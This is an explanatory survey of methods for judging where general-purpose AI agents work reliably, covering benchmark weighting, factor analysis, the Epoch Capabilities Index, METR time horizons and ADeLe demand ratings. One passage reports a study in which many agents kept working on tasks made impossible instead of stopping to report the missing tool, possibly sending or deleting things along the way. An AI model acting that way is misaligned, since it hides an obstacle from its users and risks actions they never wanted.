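# Determining the range of tasks in which a general-purpose AI system works reliably

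## Taskable AI systems and what a benchmark score says about them

Taskable AI systems use their own reasoning and planning to try to carry out whatever task a user assigns. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job, a taskable system may be asked to plan a holiday itinerary and then to repair a payroll script, though its makers wrote no separate program for either. The most familiar examples today are agents that run on large language models. Given an instruction, the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result, and then chooses another action, continuing until it stops.

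People who rely on a general-purpose AI system need to know its range of applicability, meaning the tasks and conditions in which it succeeds often enough, and fails harmlessly enough, for their intended use. They usually have only a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of test cases that the system gets right. A system can score high and still fail often on the tasks a particular user cares about.

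### Where the term comes from

The word "taskable" is older than language-model agents. Researchers on cognitive architectures, which are general designs for intelligent programs, used "taskability" to mean the number and variety of tasks an architecture could carry out on command. Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, applied the term to systems that take high-level tasks from users and carry them out over many steps, however they reason and plan. The paper's examples are a household robot that sets the table or does the laundry on request, a factory robot that helps workers with heavy assemblies, and a digital assistant that plans a vacation around its user's preferences.

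Srivastava wanted a way to compare such systems by how well they suit the people who operate them, whatever their internal design. Srivastava proposes that a system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely and to learn how to do so. Without the second requirement, the maker of an unsafe product could always blame the operator's lack of training. The paper then sets out five dimensions of evaluation.

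- E1: how inclusive the set of operators is. A system that only people with a doctorate in AI can run scores badly.
- E2: how easily operators can change the system's behaviour.
- E3: which tasks people can use the system for.
- E4: what safety guarantees the system offers, such as an upper bound on risk under stated conditions.
- E5: how easily people can learn to use it, and at what cost in training.

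The dimensions trade off against each other. Almost anyone can run a robot vacuum cleaner, because it does one job and the likely damage is a tugged cable. Industrial robots can do far more harm, so factories fence them off and let only skilled engineers change what they do. In both cases safety comes from limiting the tasks, the operators or both. A language-model agent has neither limit, because anyone who can type can operate it, one sentence can change its behaviour, and nobody has written down the full range of its tasks. E3 is therefore the dimension most in need of an answer.

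An AI system can also accept tasks that it is unable to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a five-grade scale of generality based on mastery, from an agent that masters a single specialty, such as one game, to one that can do every human cognitive task. A language-model agent will typically attempt requests from every grade, including those in which it has mastered nothing.

### Why the designer cannot check every task in advance

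Engineers normally establish what a machine can do safely before they sell it. In a process called verification and validation, they specify the properties the machine must have, then prove or test that the design has them. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2025 tutorial by Srivastava and Verma, gives the example of a car controller. The car's velocity must always be between 0 and 20, and it must be 0 when the car reaches its destination. Engineers can check both properties because they know what the car is for.

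In 2024 Srivastava and Fainekos argued in *Safety Beyond Verification* that taskable systems remove this starting point. The designer may not know what users will ask for, and is even less likely to know what behaviour the system will compute in response. The designer builds a planning or learning algorithm, and the system produces a sequence of actions only when a user sets it a task in a particular place. The argument also applies to a system that never changes after release but plans afresh for each request.

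Their example is a hospital robot. Its designers can still prove that it never exceeds a certain speed or acceleration, whatever its task, and Srivastava and Fainekos regard such proofs as necessary. Hospital staff also need to know whether the robot could take critical medication to the wrong room, and whether they can count on it to deliver a life-saving drug in an emergency. The answers depend on wards and routines that the designers never saw. Ordinary product support would not settle these questions either. When a car vibrates under braking, a mechanic can work from a known, finite set of parts. A robot that has adapted to one hospital would need its own engineering study, and the results would not transfer easily to the same model elsewhere. Srivastava and Verma write that "The designer is out of the loop", which leaves users to find out whether their own task is safe to assign.

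This somewhat overstates the designer's ignorance in the case of commercial language-model agents, because their vendors plainly have uses in mind. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reviewed the marketed uses of 102 such products and found that they fell into three broad categories: orchestration, creation and insight. But "creation" covers both a birthday card and a legal brief, so the category gives an engineer no definite property to verify. Users are not well placed to know what an agent can do either. In the same study, 31 people tried representative tasks on two agents of the time, Operator and Manus. They were generally impressed, though the agents' abilities did not match what they had supposed. Today's agents are much stronger, but it is no easier to tell where their abilities end.

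### The range and the score, stated formally

Let p(x, c) be the probability that a system succeeds on task x under conditions c. The conditions cover everything outside the task itself: how the user words the request, which tools are available, how long the documents are, what other software is running. Let t be the lowest success rate that the use can tolerate, h(x, c) the harm that a failure would do, and H the most harm the user will accept. The range of applicability is the set

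R = { (x, c) : p(x, c) ≥ t and h(x, c) ≤ H }.

Both t and H depend on what the system is used for, so one system has many ranges. Someone who wants ideas for a slogan can accept a success rate of 50%, but the hospital needs a higher one, and would want a limit on harm even at 99%.

An instance is one concrete case of a task. For example, "cancel a flight" is a task, and "cancel Tuesday's flight to Osaka on a non-refundable ticket" is an instance of it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) assigns a success probability to each instance, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The p of a task is then an average of these probabilities over its instances. If a task is defined too broadly, it can include both instances the system handles reliably and instances it doesn't.

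The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions. A model can arrange a meeting if its harness opens the user's calendar, but otherwise it can only draft the invitation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness working together. A published score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and a company that puts the same model into its own harness has changed that combination.

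*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) shows how much a task can depend on one tool, and why the definition needs its limit on harm. The researchers collected successful runs by several agents, identified the tools that all the successful strategies depended on, and removed one of them. This made the task impossible, so p was zero for every model. But across nine models, the rate at which agents carried on with an impossible task instead of stopping ranged from 23.5% to 73.9%. An agent that carries on may send or delete something along the way, while stopping to report the missing tool takes up only a few minutes of the user's time.

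Success here means that the user gets what they meant. Srivastava and Verma identify four points at which this can go wrong: between the user's intent and the instruction, between the instruction and the goal the system adopts, between that goal and the behaviour it computes, and between that behaviour and the real outcome. Benchmark tasks largely remove the first gap. Anthropic advises test writers to choose tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to include everything the grader checks in the task description. This is good advice for a test, but ordinary requests are seldom so clear, so the measured p is the p for unusually good instructions. The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

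### One score, many systems

A benchmark score S is a weighted average of p:

S = Σ w(x, c) · p(x, c),

where the weights w add up to 1 and reflect how many instances of each kind the benchmark contains. Milletarì and Kundu give a small case. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first makes up three quarters of the mix, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Swap the proportions and the same agent averages 0.65.

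Suppose an office assistant succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 30% of tasks that involve long documents. On a benchmark that is 90% routine, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5%. In a workplace that splits its requests evenly between the two kinds, the same assistant succeeds on 62.5%. As the table shows, p cannot be worked out from the score without more information. System A is this assistant, and B, C and D are other imaginary systems with the same score.

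| System | Routine tasks | Long-document tasks | Benchmark (90/10) | Workplace (50/50) | In range if t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% | routine only |
| B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | neither |
| C | 98.3% | 0% | 88.5% | 49.2% | routine only |
| D | 87.2% | 100% | 88.5% | 93.6% | long-document only |

C and D are the extreme cases. A buyer who knows only the score of 88.5% and the two mixes can conclude that the workplace figure lies between 49.2% and 93.6%. The buyer also can't tell from the score which kind of task, if either, the system does reliably.

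A bigger test would not close the 26-point gap between the benchmark and the workplace, because the gap comes entirely from how the tasks are weighted. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. They show that the variance of an average over M instances, with N attempts at each, has two parts: the variance of success probabilities between instances, divided by M, and the average variance between attempts at the same instance, divided by M × N. For system A, a benchmark of 1,000 instances with one attempt each has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and unlimited attempts at the same instances would reduce it to about 0.6.

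The same ambiguity appears in real results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. NIST also compares two sets of problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The language models it tested averaged roughly 83% on both. Success on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less between repeated attempts at the same question, than success on the logic problems. A user could therefore hope to learn which table questions to avoid, while more of the failures on the logic questions are due to chance.

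In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far 25 popular benchmarks depart from an even weighting across difficulty levels. They estimated each question's difficulty from the success rates of models of very different strength, placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly along it. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, this distance was at least a tenth of the scale. Eight had an empty stretch at least a tenth of the scale wide, and a model can improve at those difficulties without any change in its score. They also proved that the same kind of distance, taken between a benchmark and the mix of difficulties a user cares about, limits the benchmark's error in measuring the difference between two models, provided that this difference changes only gradually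 with difficulty.

Sun and colleagues say that an uneven benchmark is no worse for a user whose own work is uneven in the same way, so their figure of 10 is not a count of bad benchmarks. A single axis of difficulty is also coarse, since long documents and hard algebra may fall at the same point on it.

The natural remedy is to publish results by category and let each user apply their own weights. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) partly does this by offering a measure, reported alongside accuracy, of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. Reweighting does what the table does when the categories match the user's work and each is fairly uniform, but it fails for tasks and conditions that no category contains. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that benchmarks are needed because nobody can test a system on every input and in every deployment,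 so a sample has to serve as a proxy.

### Moving from the test to other tasks

Tasks or conditions are out of distribution when they come from a different mix than the one used to test or fit the system. The evenly split workplace is a mild case, since it contains familiar kinds of task in new proportions. Nguyen cites a more severe case, from a study of image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set of only pasture photographs gives no success rate for beaches, so there are no beach results to reweight. Nguyen adds that no robust general criterion exists for deciding when an input is out of distribution. A user may therefore move outside the tested tasks and conditions without any sign of it.

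Even inside that region, the score may reflect something other than the ability the benchmark is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a model answering graduate-level science questions. If the questions and answers were in the model's training data, a high score could come from memory, and the test would have poor construct validity as a measure of scientific reasoning. The guide distinguishes this from external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real conditions. A science exam without leaked questions could measure scientific reasoning well and still be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a laboratory. Audits of existing benchmarks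 have looked for both kinds of fault.

How much validity is needed depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) first distinguishes claims about a criterion, such as the share of support tickets an agent resolves, from claims about a construct, such as reasoning ability. A claim that (x, c) lies in the range is nearly always about a criterion, so a benchmark that reports on a construct needs a further argument to connect the construct to that criterion.

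### Judging a prediction of success

Nobody can measure p on every task, so determining the range requires predicting p on untested tasks. Two properties of these predictions matter and are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. If a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of succeeding on each of 100 instances and the system succeeds on about 80, the forecasts are well calibrated.

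Discrimination is how well predictions separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For example, if two successes had predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures had 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

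System A shows why a user needs both. A forecaster who knows only the benchmark score can predict 88.5% for every instance. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, but their AUROC is 0.5 because they are the same for every instance. In the evenly split workplace, they are 26 points too high. A forecaster who predicts 95% for routine tasks and 30% for long documents is calibrated in both places, reaches an AUROC of about 0.79 on the benchmark, and, unlike the first, can say which jobs to hand over.

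### Six views on how to find the range

Researchers and developers disagree about where that extra knowledge should come from.

- One view is that a single scale of general capability is informative enough, because systems that do well on some tests tend to do well on others; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a model of this sort to average scores on many benchmarks.
- Others would rate how much of each ability a task demands, and compare those demands with a profile of the system's abilities.
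- A more direct approach is to test the system on samples of real work and count how often the result is good enough to use.
- Some researchers hold that reliability needs measurements of its own, since average success leaves out whether a system succeeds every time, and how badly it fails when it does not.
- Srivastava's group would query the system itself, with a program that sets it tasks in a simulator and builds a readable description of what it can do.
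- Safety engineers tend to start from the other end: they fix the conditions of use in advance, validate the system within them, and keep it out of everything else.

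## The view that one general capability scale is informative enough

A language model that does well on mathematics tests usually does well on tests of coding, science and general knowledge too. If this pattern is strong enough, users don't need to test a model on every kind of task. They could decide whether to give it a job based on one number for its general capability and a rough idea of how hard the job is. Estimating that number takes only a handful of benchmarks, and people can then use it to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

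Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to correlate every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. The leading component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, and for more of the variation in language models' scores.

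### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis measures how much of such a pattern a few hidden variables could account for. The analyst starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales every column to the same average and spread, and calculates how closely each pair of columns moves together. The analyst then looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

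x = Lf + e,

where x holds one model's benchmark scores and f holds its levels on the factors. L holds the loadings, which are numbers for how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The last term, e, is everything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. If there is only one factor, the square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains.

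Principal component analysis is similar but leaves out e, so it can count a benchmark's quirks as ability. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first component has a size of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 out of a total of 5, and explains 84% of the variation. Even random data have a largest component, so analysts use a check called parallel analysis. They shuffle the scores within each column thousands of times, and keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all its counterparts in the shuffled tables.

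In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Krakauer ran a principal component analysis on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science, using the 19 models that had scores on all five. The first component explained 90% of the variation, and the five benchmarks contributed to it almost equally.

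### Whether the factor is weakening

Part of that 90% is due to release dates. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores in any collection that spans several years will correlate strongly. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the residuals. The first component still explained 77% of their variance, and parallel analysis still supported it.

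The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline over time in how much of the variation in benchmark scores the first component explains. On the five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to laboratories moving from one shared recipe (bigger networks, more data) to specialisation. For models released since September 2024, the figure was 64% on four benchmarks, and a second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from recall of facts.

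This evidence is weak. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and no second factor passed that check in any of the larger sets. Parallel analysis shows only that a general factor exists in each period, not that the drop from 92% to 77%, with seven models on each side, is more than chance. Saturation could also produce a drop. When most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, so its correlations with other benchmarks shrink, whether or not the models have become more specialised.

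Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with 7 of them negative. Krakauer interpreted this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a component, the subtraction by itself forces the average correlation to about −0.25, because each model's remainders then add up to about zero. The correlations between particular pairs may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53).

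### How much depends on the models and benchmarks chosen

Critics object that a general factor depends on which models and tests are analyzed. Its size does vary a good deal, even within one study.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
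| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 77% |
| Krakauer, one benchmark added | 9 | 6 benchmarks | 62% |
| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 72% of shared variation |
| Kearns, rescaled scores | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 41% of shared variation |

Krakauer's extra benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on the programming benchmark. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so both the models and the benchmarks changed between those two rows.

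Kearns used open models and the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Kearns suspected that the large factor in the raw scores was mostly a stand-in for model size, and built a statistical model in which size affects ability and ability affects scores. Kearns also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve. Together, these changes replaced the one large factor with two of similar importance. However, a version with the rescaling but without model size produced nearly the same split, so the rescaling seems to explain most of the change. An analyst can therefore make a dominant factor look much less dominant while using the same models and tests.

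Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension and precision. Two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, had quite different profiles on the eight factors. The number of factors depends partly on the method, which combined a size threshold that tends to retain too many factors with a target of explaining 85% of the variation. A dominant factor could still underlie these eight skills.

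The largest study partly supports this view. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks to compare six possible factor structures. They preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. They call the assumption of a single factor untenable, but they found the general factor strong and stable when they resampled the questions.

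The defenders' best reply to the objection is that although the percentage varies, a large general factor still appears when the time trend is removed and the questions are changed. It need not be the only factor to be useful. It is good enough for sorting strong models from weak ones, but not for choosing among the leaders. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after allowing for differences such as who had submitted them, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

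### From a factor to a scale

A user needs the factor in a form that gives probabilities of success. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, provides one. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope a sets how quickly P rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model has a 73% chance on a question one unit below its ability and a 5% chance on one three units above it. If a model can guess the right option with probability c, as on a multiple-choice test, the formula becomes c + (1 − c)P.

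A computer estimates the unknown abilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit the observed results. Two models that share no tests can still get comparable values, as long as other models' results link their tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating a whole benchmark as one item and its score as P. The launch version, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combined nearly 40 benchmarks. A model counts as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any prediction, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. It gives a model a value only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks.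 A curve fitted for each benchmark converts an ECI value back into an expected score.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the latest record, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, on November 11. Differences of a few points mean little. In late 2025, for example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro a value of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch has since changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new uncertainty estimates as better justified. Within weeks, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed to a weakness at the top of the scale. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement can matter,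 because 99% and 99.9% are far apart in log-odds (4.6 and 6.9).

Epoch AI also chooses the benchmarks, looking for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. When it launched the index, it planned to let users who disagreed with its choice select their own subset. It warns that developers sometimes optimise for particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' index values, and that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very good in its own field.

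### The 50% time horizon

An ECI value has no meaning on its own, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with familiar units. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, according to METR's fitted curve.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR first timed people on software tasks, paying them to take part and adding extra money for speed or success. Some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average.) Leaving out the failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed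 longest are the most likely to give up. The models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit.

For each model separately, METR fits a curve of success against task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability. If h is five hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks. To get an interval around h, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. Until March 2026 its fit mistakenly included a penalty term, so the earlier published horizons were not quite the best-fitting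 ones.

A five-hour horizon is an average over METR's tasks, nearly all of which are in software. It doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person less time than that. A model with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks might succeed half the time on each of them, or always on half of them and never on the rest.

In METR's original results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the upper end of that model's interval at 2.3 times the estimate. The enlarged set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's published results for 26 models, but its latest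 observation is from April 2026, so it leaves out the models now at the top of the ECI.

When the ECI launched, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long, or several working days. METR's published set has too few long tasks to check such a figure well. Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024 on both scales, by 90% on the ECI but only 40% on the time horizon. A commenter on Epoch AI's launch post preferred the ECI as a measure of general capability because it uses a larger and more varied set of data, while the time horizon mainly reflects consistency on longer coding tasks.

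### From a model's place on the scale to a user's task

The item response formula predicts that, if every slope is positive, the more capable of two models is at least as likely to succeed on every task. Two models of equal ability would also have the same range of applicability. A single scale therefore could not describe both A and D, two of the imaginary office systems with equal scores of 88.5%, because A was better at routine tasks and D at long documents.

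A model with a higher general score can still do worse in a particular domain. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra had 164 and Fable had 167. These gaps are small, but the gap in professional tax work was larger. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark includes 50 tax assignments, and an attempt passes only if it meets a 95% threshold on a detailed marking scheme. Despite its higher overall ECI, Astra passed 4.8% of its attempts, while Fable passed 9.6%.

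The low pass rates matter as much as the order. Factor analysis first rescales every benchmark to the same average, which removes the information about how hard each one is. A benchmark on which every model scores below 11% can therefore still correlate perfectly with the others. The item response formula includes difficulty, but someone has to estimate it from results on that task, which a user with a new kind of task doesn't have.

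A factor that explains 75% of the variation also does not precisely predict a model's score on each benchmark. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the unexplained quarter of the variance leaves a standard deviation of 10 points, because the square root of 0.25 is a half. Even if the factor explains 90%, about 6 points remain. These are errors in predicting the average over a whole benchmark, and predicting which questions the model will get wrong is a further problem.

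Kearns tested prediction directly on BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relation between capabilities and success to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask and used it to predict the top 20%. This was a generous test for a single scale, since the capability estimates had five dimensions and thousands of models had already attempted the subtask. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 for Kearns's own method, 1.47 for one based on principal components, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

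Those errors are on the rescaled scores. If one unit is roughly one unit of log-odds, and guessing is ignored, a typical error with the best method is equivalent to the difference between scores of 50% and 75%. Capability estimates from the other subtasks were an excellent guide to some new subtasks and close to useless for others. The squared error was 0.08 on questions about a small table of penguins, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 57%, and 5.88 on questions about when a person could have been somewhere, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 92%.

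Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, as defenders of the general factor would expect. But scores on one part, a puzzle about patterns in images, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09, from ten models at most). In another part, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with only an image of the boxes to 0.99 when the researchers added the same information as text, though its general ability had not changed.

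Defenders of a single scale can fairly answer that it is meant for broad mixtures of work, where strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and research planning. Fable 5.1 and Astra, which are two points apart on the general index, both averaged 65%. For narrower work, Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which together form a short ability profile.

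## The view that abilities should be matched to task demands

Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity rank models within each field, but a user with a particular job also needs to know how much the job demands. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate this with a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate across all attempts isn't enough on its own to predict the result at the next bar, because the rate depends on how high the earlier bars were. But someone who knows that the athlete can clear two metres can predict a failure at three metres, because the ability and the demand are both measured in metres.

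José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou, Lucy Cheke and their colleagues want to give AI evaluation scales of this kind. They use many scales because a general-purpose system has many abilities and a task makes many demands. Reading a contract, for example, may take a lot of verbal comprehension and hardly any arithmetic. They argue that if someone can rate the demands of a new task, they can predict whether a system will succeed at it, even if nobody has tested the system on anything similar. Prunty and colleagues add that being able to predict failures can matter more than a high score. An employer who knows which jobs a system will fail can give those jobs to people, but if the failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all of the system's work.

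### How ADeLe rates questions

The group's main tool is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a collection of test questions, each rated for what it demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) presented it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in Nature in April. They tried it on 15 language models: six from OpenAI, from the very weak Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1; five sizes of Meta's Llama 3; and four small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The preprint (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) covers the same models and reports the same main results.

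The ratings come from 18 rubrics, which are written scales for how much of something a question requires. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books or online. The other is volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the question. Ten easy additions in one question have a high volume, but they need no more skill at arithmetic than one addition. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is how often a guess would fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

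Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with a description and three sample questions for every level. In one psychological test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

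To make a 3 on one scale comparable with a 3 on another, the researchers linked the levels to how rare success is among people. Roughly one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They took this rule of thumb from education statistics and extended it to all 18 scales, leaving a proper calibration on human test results for later.

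People can apply the rubrics, but only slowly. Five of the researchers rated samples of 50 questions for each scale, and usually needed 30 to 60 minutes per sample. At that speed, one person would need between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to rate the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to read each question with a rubric and assign a level. Its ratings agreed with the researchers' consensus at an average of 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. An open model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model 0.74.

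The questions came from 20 benchmarks, mostly from AI conferences in 2024. The researchers took up to 500 questions from each of 63 tasks, for a total of 21,996. They then removed questions that GPT-4o rated as badly flawed, a few that it failed to annotate, and those on which two grading models did not agree about whether GPT-4o's own answer was right. This left 16,108 questions and 289,944 ratings.

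### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

The ratings can be used to check construct validity directly. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions demand a good deal of that ability (an average level of at least 2) and vary enough in how much they demand (a standard deviation of at least 1). They call a benchmark specific if the average demand for everything it does not claim to measure is below 2. They chose these cut-offs themselves. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was, by these criteria, sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences but not to logic.

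This helps explain why a model can do well on one "reasoning" benchmark and badly on another. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. It scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems, but much more knowledge of science. People who cite such scores to argue about whether language models "can reason" may therefore be comparing tests of different things.

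### From answers to an ability profile

When Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's ability on one of their 18 scales, they have to account for what each question demands on the other 17. If a system fails a question that needs level 3 scientific knowledge and level 5 logical reasoning, it is unclear whether a lack of scientific knowledge was the cause. The researchers therefore count a question towards a level on one scale only if none of its other demands is higher, so this question would not count towards level 3 in science. They call the questions that remain the "dominant slice". For knowledge of the natural sciences, it contains 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

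They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as demand rises. The system's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds 50% of the time. They calculate it as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the curve starts close to 100%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences.

The same model answered 62% of the questions in that slice correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of each level-5 question would lower its score to below 40%, but it would still get the same share right at each level, so its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate uses only the model's own answers, so, unlike a factor, it does not depend on which other models are in the study.

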